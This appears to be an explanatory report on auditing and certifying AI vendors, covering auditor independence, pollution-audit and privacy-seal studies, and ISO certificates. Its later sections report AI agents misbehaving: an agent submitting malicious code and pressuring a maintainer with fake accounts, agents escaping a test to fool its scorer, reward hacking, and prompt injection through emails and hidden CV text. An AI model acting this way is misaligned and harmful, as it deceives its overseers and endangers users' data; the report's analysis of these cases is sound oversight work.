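Serious assessments are expensive. Apollo's team of six spent four months, or about 500 working days in total, on four claims about one developer. An audit of the recruiting vendor's AI management system might take fewer than ten days. Desai warns that if assurance costs too much for smaller developers, part of the market will go without it.

The cost is easy to defend for the largest companies because they can spread it across so many customers. A $3 million assessment would come to $10 per customer for a developer with 300,000 business customers, but $10,000 per customer for one with 300. Desai's proposal to demand less of small developers makes sense if their models also carry less risk, which will not always be true because a small company can release a powerful model.

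Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. A rival could profit from their training methods, and a thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers. A developer can let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Assessors can usually test a model on the developer's computers, without copying the weights elsewhere.

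Keeping evidence confidential protects the developer, but outsiders still have to trust a conclusion whose evidence they cannot read. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. The public copy of PwC's assessment of Facebook lacked a passage that readers needed and gave no indication of this. Apollo has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which is a good remedy, and an employer can check whether other assessors have the same right.

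The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. If all six signatories wanted a team as large as Apollo's, they would need 36 people who understand how models might deceive their developers, for this subject alone. Assessors would also have to start again often, because a developer can replace a model before a four-month study of it ends. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

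Accounting firms could supply many more assessors. Desai argues that accountants know how to examine governance, controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. She adds that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations work together or subcontract to each other, and that the field set up an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities. They also want to automate checks on the parts of a system that change fastest, so that people can examine what changes more slowly, such as how a company makes decisions.

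These measures will take years, but the accord gives the companies only until the end of December, so some of the first auditors may be learning the work as they do it. A short, narrow assessment by people who know the subject would be worth more than a broad one by people who don't, as long as the report is clear about what the assessors left out.

While there are so few outside assessors, they are unlikely to make hiring a high priority. The recruiting vendor will have to do part of the missing assessment itself, by repeating its tests with altered CVs whenever the developer changes the model. If the developer lets customers stay on a fixed version for some months, the vendor can finish those tests before using the new version on any applicant.

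## Choosing an auditor and checking its independence

The recruiting vendor picks most of its own auditors, and an employer usually learns their names from the finished reports. A director of the vendor can ask the questions below before hiring an auditor, and an employer can ask them afterwards. Desai calls independence "something you have to demonstrate", so a statement of it in the report is not enough.

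### Who pays

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, so it can shop for a lenient one. Suppose three firms bid to audit the recruiting vendor. Two want to see the source code, while the third has a reputation for asking few questions. The third charges less because it does less work, and the vendor can expect a clean report from it. Even without a bribe, hiring that firm would give the other two a reason to ask for less next time.

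Credit ratings provide some evidence about whether payment affects independence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

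An employer should ask who paid the auditor, how much, and whether any of the fee depended on the result. It can also ask what share of the auditor's income comes from the vendor or from whoever introduced the two. A very low fee is a warning sign, since it may not cover the work described in the report.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing auditors' incentives makes their reports more honest. Since 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator.

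The system's rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose its certificate. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

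The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
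- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
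| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Many auditors seem to have invented figures just under the limit, which attract less attention than very low ones. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

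In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories that were not paying them. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

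The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts and many of them stayed above the limits. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limits.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered. But all the auditors in the new system started receiving this pay at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

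### What carries over to AI

A back-check works because two people who measure the same pipe in the same way should get nearly the same number. Some facts about the recruiting assistant can be checked like this. Two auditors with the same hiring records should calculate the same impact ratio, and a second accountant can look up the same 25 file openings and see whether each has a request number.

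Tests of the assistant's behaviour are harder to repeat. Suppose one tester reports that 2 of 100 doctored CVs fooled the assistant, and a second tester finds 7 of 100. The gap could be due to chance, different CVs or a new version of the language model. If both used 1,000 comparable CVs on the same version and found 20 and 70, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the first tester would need to account for the difference. The vendor's claim that it governs AI responsibly can't be checked this way, because there is no agreed measurement to repeat.

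Gujarat also had a regulator that could act on bad audit results. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. By contrast, the recruiting vendor risks only losing a sale, and only if the employer reads the report.

Random assignment needs many competent auditors too. In Gujarat, 42 firms took part in the first year, and auditors offered more capacity than the new system needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, so a random draw among them could assign a specialist in biological weapons to a question about deception. Random assignment would be more practical for SOC 2 reports and bias audits, which many firms can do.

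Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but the results are still good evidence that certificates and limits on repeat business do not keep auditors honest when the client can choose a more obliging firm.

### Who chose the scope and who built the controls

Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system, as could happen with the vendor's ISO certificate for its chat window. An employer should ask who drafted the scope, what the auditor first proposed, and whether the auditor could widen it during the work. An auditor who may follow applicants' answers from the chat window into the ranking model is much more useful than one who must stop at the chat window.

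The same firm should not design the controls and then judge them. AIUC, for example, helps companies close gaps before it tests and certifies them. A lead auditor who was recently the vendor's head of compliance also has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships and requiring waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

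Compliance software complicates this check. Many vendors buy a platform that drafts their policies, collects their evidence and introduces them to an accountant. An accountant who gets most of its clients through that platform has a reason to please the platform's provider, even if it has no other connection with the vendor. An employer should ask which platform the vendor used and whether the accountant did its own risk assessment.

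### Competence and supervision

A firm may be excellent at one part of an audit and new to another. Brundage and colleagues describe ordinary security auditing as mature, but methods for testing AI-specific weaknesses as much less developed. Twenty years of SOC 2 work would be a good reason to trust an accountant on access to applicants' files, but it is little evidence that the team can attack a language model. The vendor should ask for the names and experience of the people who will do the tests, because the partner who presents the bid may not be one of them. The vendor can test their expertise by asking how many doctored CVs they would use and why.

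For an ISO certificate, the accreditation body checks the auditor. A licensed certified public accountant (CPA) must sign a SOC 2 report, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. An employer can therefore look up the licence and ask for the firm's latest peer review report, in which another accountant has assessed the firm's work.

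There is much less to look up about assessors of frontier AI. Eight organisations, including METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on shared standards. Membership shows some commitment to those standards, but it does not replace having an outsider inspect the assessor's files.

### Reporting bad news and paying for mistakes

An auditor has to be able to report a finding the client dislikes. An employer should ask whether the vendor's contract lets the auditor publish its conclusions or lets the vendor cancel the work and keep the draft, and whether the auditor would tell customers if it withdrew its opinion. Past reports can also help show whether an auditor is independent. METR's published doubts about Anthropic's sabotage report, for example, are better evidence of METR's independence than a promise would be.

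An auditor that takes no money from its client can still face pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need developers' cooperation to get access to future models, so they may hesitate to publish something embarrassing. Desai adds that after a serious finding, the client may dispute it or try to narrow the audit's scope. The client and auditor should agree beforehand that the client may correct factual errors but may not rewrite the conclusion.

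Finally, the auditor should have something to lose. Suppose an honest, unfavourable report would cost it a client worth $60,000 in future profit. If money were the only consideration, honesty would pay only when

chance of discovery × loss if discovered > $60,000

The loss would have to exceed $300,000 if the chance of discovery were 20%, and $6 million if it were 1%, which a small firm could not pay. Raising the chance of discovery is therefore often more practical than raising the fine.

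Accountants can lose their livelihood over bad audits. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the audit firm BF Borgers and permanently suspended it for running a "sham auditing mill", according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Auditor Fraud Scandal Further Highlights Need to Properly Vet Audit Firms*. The firm could no longer audit financial statements filed with the agency, and the SEC (2024) warned that this would affect a significant number of companies. An AI tester without a professional licence may have only its reputation and its contract at stake, so an employer should ask what cap the contract puts on damages.

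### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American compliance-software start-up that investors had valued at $300 million, of producing fake compliance reports. The writer, who used the name DeepDelver and claimed to be a former client, also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign certification firms, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

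The most specific allegations concern a spreadsheet, leaked in late 2025, that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another compliance vendor, repeats the accuser's claims that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and that the auditors' conclusions and test results were filled in before clients had supplied their company descriptions or any evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a further accusation that Delve sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports.

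Delve denies fraud and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. On 3 April its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, blamed a "malicious actor" and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots. Infinity Compliance reports that Kaushik apologised the next day for operational gaps during rapid growth and announced a new network of auditors and free repeat audits for all customers. He did not admit fraud by apologising for these gaps, but the offer of new audits suggests that Delve knew customers could no longer rely on the old ones.

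Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Several clients, including the software company Lovable, said they were moving to rivals.

The AICPA has responded with a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* services page, saying it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises action against members who broke professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. The notice contains no findings, so readers should treat the accusations as unproven.

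### How a reader could have noticed

If the allegations are true, a customer's security team could have read one of these reports carefully and found nothing wrong, because near-identical reports look suspicious only when seen side by side. An employer that buys from several vendors may have two or three reports from the same audit firm to compare.

Some repetition across an auditor's reports is normal because accountants use standard wording for their opinions, but the tests should differ because a payroll company and a recruiting vendor face different risks. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* lists identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures among the warning signs. It advises peer reviewers who see these to compare several SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners.

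An employer with only one report can still check whether it describes the right company. The recruiting vendor's report should mention the rented language model, the ranking tool and the people who may open applicants' files. If it could equally describe a payroll company, the employer should ask what the auditor did. The employer should also compare the signing date with the period covered. If a Type 2 report covers January to June and was signed on 2 July, the auditor had almost no time to test the end of the period.

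The vendor's staff may know more about the audit than is in the report. DeepDelver, in *Delve*, complained of "how little actual work" clients had to do and described pre-filled forms. An employer can ask to speak to the engineer who showed the auditor the access logs. If nobody remembers such a meeting, the auditor may never have examined the logs. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may be liable, so these checks also protect the employer.

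### Accreditation, peer review and a public overseer

Desai wants the companies that signed the White House accord to agree on minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, and independent quality review. Her firm sells accredited audits and would gain from rules that exclude less qualified rivals, but her demands are sensible. Accreditation would let a buyer check one register instead of investigating every auditor. The main argument against relying on accreditation comes from Gujarat, where auditors needed official certificates and many still filed false readings. An accreditation body can establish that a firm can do the work, but it sees only a few of the firm's audits.

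Peer reviewers examine an accounting firm's finished work. If the firm issues SOC 2 reports, the reviewer must cover that work, read the working papers and interview staff, according to the AICPA. The AICPA planned to contact these firms' reviewers earlier, starting in June 2026, and its experts re-examine some reviewers' conclusions. But firms that never enrol are not reviewed, accountants may be lenient with each other, and a reviewer who happens to pick a good file can miss many copied ones.

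Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 to regulate the auditors of listed companies. In March 2025 the board permanently revoked the registration of a firm that had 28 listed companies as clients, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Accell Audit & Compliance, P.A. Permanently Revoked by the PCAOB*.

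The board also criticises large firms. Posner's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte* recounts how the board published a finding in 2011 that Deloitte's auditors had too often accepted client managers' views as evidence. PwC's assessments of Facebook similarly relied on management's account, but no comparable public body inspected them.

A serious objection to copying the board for AI is that it would be too slow. In June 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published its inspection of an audit for a financial year that ended in 2023. By the time a similar report on the recruiting assistant appeared, the vendor might have replaced the language model several times. An overseer would also need experts from the same small pool as the auditors. And supervision does not catch every bad firm early, since BF Borgers ran its audit mill while the board was already supervising such firms.

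### Pooled payment, rotation and liability

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to the audited company paying its auditor directly. Insurers or large business customers could pay, a regulator could run a fund, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but recommend no model yet because there is little evidence on how well each works. Two of the authors work for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers took a larger role.

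To have the recruiting vendor audited, two hundred employers could each pay $500 into a $100,000 fund, and the fund's manager would choose the auditor. Some employers would wait for the others to pay and then ask for the report. The manager could also have favourites or choose the cheapest bid. If an insurer paid instead, the auditor would have a reason to look for expensive failures, but perhaps not for good applicants being quietly rejected, since they rarely make claims.

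Changing only who pays the auditor may achieve little. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depend on each other. A factory could pay its auditor on the side if there were no back-checks, and even a back-checked auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency if auditors were not assigned at random. An employer could copy more of the reform by choosing the auditor from a list the vendor accepts and paying a second firm to repeat a fifth of the tests without notice.

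Compulsory rotation, in which a company must change auditors every few years, limits how close the two become. A new auditor may also find what the last one missed. Three former heads of the SEC supported rotation when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. New auditors need time to learn a client's systems, and in a field this small the replacement may know less about AI. The company also still chooses its next auditor. Under Gujarat's three-year limit, a factory that lost one lenient auditor could hire another.

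Liability would let an employer or applicant recover losses from a careless auditor. It would require no new agency and would give auditors a reason to refuse audits that exclude the ranking model. But an applicant would have to find out that the software had ranked her wrongly, then prove that a competent auditor would have caught the fault. Auditors facing large claims might also charge more, promise less, or leave the work to firms with no assets to lose. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, but this will be hard to apply to AI until auditors agree on what those practices are.

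## Comparing certificates with how deployed systems behave

Even if a vendor's auditor was competent, independent and well supervised, an employer might still not know whether certified products behave better than uncertified ones. To find out, someone has to measure both in the same way. Few researchers have done this, and the most useful comparison is of websites in 2006 rather than AI.

### What a single incident can tell a buyer

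Suppose a rival of the recruiting vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and leaks 10,000 applicants' files. This leak alone would not show that the certificate is worthless, because some certified companies would still have leaks even if certification halved the number. The employer would need to compare the share of certified vendors that had leaked files with the share of uncertified ones. It would also need to know the certificate's scope, since the files may have come from a product that the auditors never examined.

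Even those shares can mislead. Large vendors are more likely to have a certificate, and they also hold more files and attract more attackers. These invented figures show how many vendors leaked files within three years:

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Large vendors | 8 of 40 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Small vendors | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All vendors | 9 of 60 (15%) | 11 of 90 (12%) |

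Among both large and small companies, certified vendors have a lower leak rate than uncertified ones. Their overall rate is higher because most of them are large, and large vendors have higher leak rates. Certified vendors may also keep better logs, and so discover leaks that uncertified ones would miss.

Real differences are hard to detect in groups this small. If 10% of certified vendors and 20% of uncertified ones leaked files, a study would need about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. No employer deals with that many vendors, though an insurer might.

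A buyer only needs to know whether certified vendors are better on average, but a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs to know whether certification improves vendors. That is harder to establish because careful companies may be more likely to apply. In Gujarat, the researchers randomly chose which factories came under the new audit system. AI vendors decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate, so comparing certified vendors with uncertified ones always leaves some doubt about whether certification caused any difference.

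### Edelman's test of a privacy seal

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an American certifier that charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

He started with about half a million of the web's most popular sites, as listed by a large internet provider, and found 924 TRUSTe members among them. He measured the sites' behaviour using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and recorded what happened. The software typed a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded programs, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. SiteAdvisor checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites as well.

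| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

The odds ratio compares the odds of being untrustworthy in the two groups:

odds ratio = (50/874) / (13,148/515,309), or about 2.2

If the certified sites had been untrustworthy at the same rate as the other sites, about 23 of them would have been untrustworthy instead of 50. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 1.7 to 3.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

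Certified sites might have done worse only because they had more features that could fail a test. A site with no sign-up form cannot send its members spam, and a site with no downloads cannot install spyware. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that had forms or downloads, and allowed for each site's popularity and type of address. The link between the seal and bad behaviour was about a third weaker than among all sites, but still statistically significant.

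Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which a lax certificate attracts the applicants who least deserve it. A famous retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and an email address entered in its form received 485 messages a week. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and revoked only two certificates in its first ten years.

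This doesn't mean the seal made sites worse. If less trustworthy sites were more likely to apply, TRUSTe could have improved every site it certified and those sites could still have been worse than average.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4%, apparently because it includes members outside the list of popular sites. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which later applicants could exploit. But he had no record of how sites behaved in the 1990s, so he judged the early members by their later conduct. Bad sites that had closed by then might be missing from the early figures, which would exaggerate the trend.

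### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first posted them. It wrote that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before earning it. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly, whereas a certifier would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

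TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they used personal data and to offer visitors a choice, but it did not limit the number of emails they could send, so a site that sent hundreds a week could have met its criteria. Edelman's comparison shows that visitors were wrong if they took the seal as a sign of a well-behaved site, but it cannot establish whether TRUSTe applied its own rules correctly.

TRUSTe also answered Edelman's criticism of four named sites. It said that two had left the programme, one had been on the membership list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new scheme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two departed sites had held their seals for at least eight and 13 months, and that their practices had been bad all along. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gave him an interest in its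 reputation.

A reader commenting below TRUSTe's reply complained about the seal's scope. The commenter quoted TRUSTe's chief executive as saying, seven years earlier, that a privacy problem at the software company RealNetworks fell outside the programme. RealNetworks had collected the data through its software, and the seal covered only its website. Few visitors to the website would have known about that limit.

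### BBBOnline and the FTC's case against TRUSTe

Edelman found a better result for BBBOnline, a rival privacy seal, with only 3 of 287 certified sites (1.0%) untrustworthy. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association with its own entry requirements, and went through a more detailed evaluation.

This fits the idea that closer checks keep bad applicants out, but it is weak evidence. At the rate for uncertified sites, about seven of the 287 would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman writes that the good result also holds among sites with forms or downloads, but the estimate in his table for those sites is in the opposite direction and is also not statistically significant.

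BBBOnline was also slow to check applicants. It had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over the company's promise to review every certified business each year. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had missed more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. A news article, *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), reports the company's explanation that the missed reviews were under 10% of those due and involved clients with multi-year contracts. Most of those contracts ran for two years, and TRUSTe reviewed the clients every other year.

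The missed reviews explain little of Edelman's result, because he posted his first findings in 2006, when the period covered by the complaint was just beginning. But they are a reason to check that a certifier does its reviews on schedule. The employer can ask the recruiting vendor for the date of its last surveillance audit and confirm it with the certifier. The final order, announced by the FTC (2015), bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

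### What happened at companies with older ISO certificates

Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why So Skeptical?* that research on web seals has concentrated on whether they make customers more trusting. In their online experiment with 757 participants, people who doubted a seal also became more suspicious of the company displaying it. This result matters to a company deciding whether to buy a seal, but it doesn't help customers judge which companies deserve their trust.

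Studies of older ISO standards have measured what companies did after certification. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster and paid higher wages. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

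Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied ISO 14001, a standard that requires a company to manage its effect on the environment but sets no limit on pollution. Among more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulated as major sources of air pollution, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for each facility's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law.

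These results are more encouraging than Edelman's, and the standards are closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than TRUSTe's seal was. Outside auditors visit the company regularly, which may discourage some of the worst applicants. The pollution study is also evidence that a management system can accompany better results even when the standard requires no particular level of performance.

Neither study removes all doubt about the cause. A company might seek ISO 9001 certification because it already plans to expand, and would have expanded without it. The benefits may also be limited to what managers set out to improve.

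It would be hard to repeat the pollution study with AI vendors. American factories must report many of their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers can compare them year by year. Recruiting vendors have no general duty to report how often their products follow hidden instructions. New York City's bias audits give some public figures on selection rates, but the tools screened different applicants for different jobs, and many employers have published nothing.

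### Three AI companies with certificates

The following cases involve companies that had announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by mid-2025.

| Company | Certificate and scope | What happened | Could the audit have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Announced January 2025, for its AI management system | A Claude model attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026 | Auditors could check whether Anthropic looks for such behaviour, but would not have to test the model |
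| Microsoft | Announced March 2025, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Researchers disclosed in June 2025 that an email could make Copilot leak a user's data | Possibly, by examining unresolved security reports |
| Workday | Announced June 2025; a buyer should check whether the scope includes applicant screening | A job applicant sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by Workday's screening software | Auditors could check whether Workday measures bias, but would not decide the legal claim |

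In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code, according to Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

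The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so its behaviour in the test was not how it would behave for an ordinary customer. Anthropic had announced its certificate about 18 months before the test. An auditor in January 2025 could have examined how the company tests new models, but could not have predicted what this one would do. The incident is a good reason to ask what Anthropic changed afterwards, and an auditor could check that on the next visit.

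The Copilot flaw is more relevant to the recruiting vendor because it resembles white text in a CV. An attacker could send someone an email containing hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, it could read the email, follow the instructions and send information from the recipient's files to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

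The certificate covered the product in this case. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) names both Copilot products and the certifier, Mastermind. Aim Security had reported the flaw in January, two months before Microsoft announced the certificate. An auditor who sampled security reports might have seen that report, but an unresolved report is not a nonconformity if staff are handling it according to the company's procedure. The auditors would have had to attack Copilot to find the flaw themselves, which the standard does not require.

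Derek Mobley alleges in a lawsuit that Workday's software screened him out of jobs because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies discriminating. Because Mobley sued more than two years before Workday announced its certificate, his rejections don't show how the certified system performs. A buyer could still ask whether Workday now compares selection rates by age, and whether its auditors looked at the results.

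OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the scope of an audit matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI has a SOC 2 Type 2 report on its business products and on the service through which developers use its models. An experiment inside the company was probably outside that scope, so the attack is poor evidence that the accountants missed anything. But a report on a company's products may reveal little about the risks of its research.

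### Certificates and measured cheating rates

Incidents reach the public unevenly, so giving many models the same test is better. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, began publishing such results on 1 December 2026. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, behaviour researchers call reward hacking.

Faisal reports that the company tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and repeated each version five times. An agent might tamper with the software that scores its work, or reach its goal by doing something it should not. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A recruiting assistant could also cheat by marking 500 applications as reviewed after reading only 50.

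GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Three of the developers have made public claims about ISO/IEC 42001, which can be set beside the results for some of their models:

| Developer | Position on ISO/IEC 42001 | Cheating rates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Says it maintains a management system under the standard | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Certified since January 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1%, Opus 5 14.1% |
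| Google | Google Cloud's certification covers its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

OpenAI has the best results of the three but makes the weakest claim. A company can "maintain" a management system without having it certified, and the list of business products in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has columns for SOC 2 and two ISO standards but not for ISO 42001. Google has a certificate, but it also has the model with the worst result.

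Gaps between models from the same developer are more informative. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A certificate for a developer's management system cannot help a buyer choose between the same developer's models, so the recruiting vendor needs test results for the version it uses.

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, and both have SOC 2 Type 2 reports, Anthropic for its commercial products. SOC 2 therefore seems to fit the ranking better, but controls over customers' data have no obvious effect on whether a model cheats. Both companies also have large research budgets, which could explain both the low cheating rates and the reports.

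A fair comparison would need the certificates of every developer in the ranking, including xAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and the makers of the four open-weight models, which scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Even then, 20 models from a handful of developers would not be 20 independent cases. If three developers were certified and three were not, the certified ones would take the top three places by chance one time in 20.

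The confidence intervals are wide because there were so few scenarios. Chance could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly due to chance, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes, according to IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026), but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models rank first. The company publishes its data but keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Keeping the questions private makes the results more useful but harder for outsiders to check.

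A model that scores well on cheating may not score well on other tests. Gray Swan also tests whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in documents, such as white text in a CV. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL obeyed the hidden instructions in 94.3% of cases, apparently when attackers had up to 15 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 17%. For an employer worried about doctored CVs, this test is more relevant than the cheating rates.

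### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

A certificate or test result is useful to an employer if good products pass much more often than poor ones. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) × P(good) / P(pass)

Suppose the employer believes, before seeing any evidence, that 70% of recruiting assistants are good, meaning that they stay within the employer's limits for leaks and manipulation. Out of 1,000 assistants, 700 would then be good and 300 poor. In this example, whose pass rates are invented, 95% of good assistants and 80% of poor ones pass a review of documents, while 90% of good assistants and 20% of poor ones pass a demanding test of behaviour.

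| | Document review | Behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Good products that pass | 665 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Poor products that pass | 240 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Chance that a product that passes is good | 665/905, or 73% | 630/690, or 91% |

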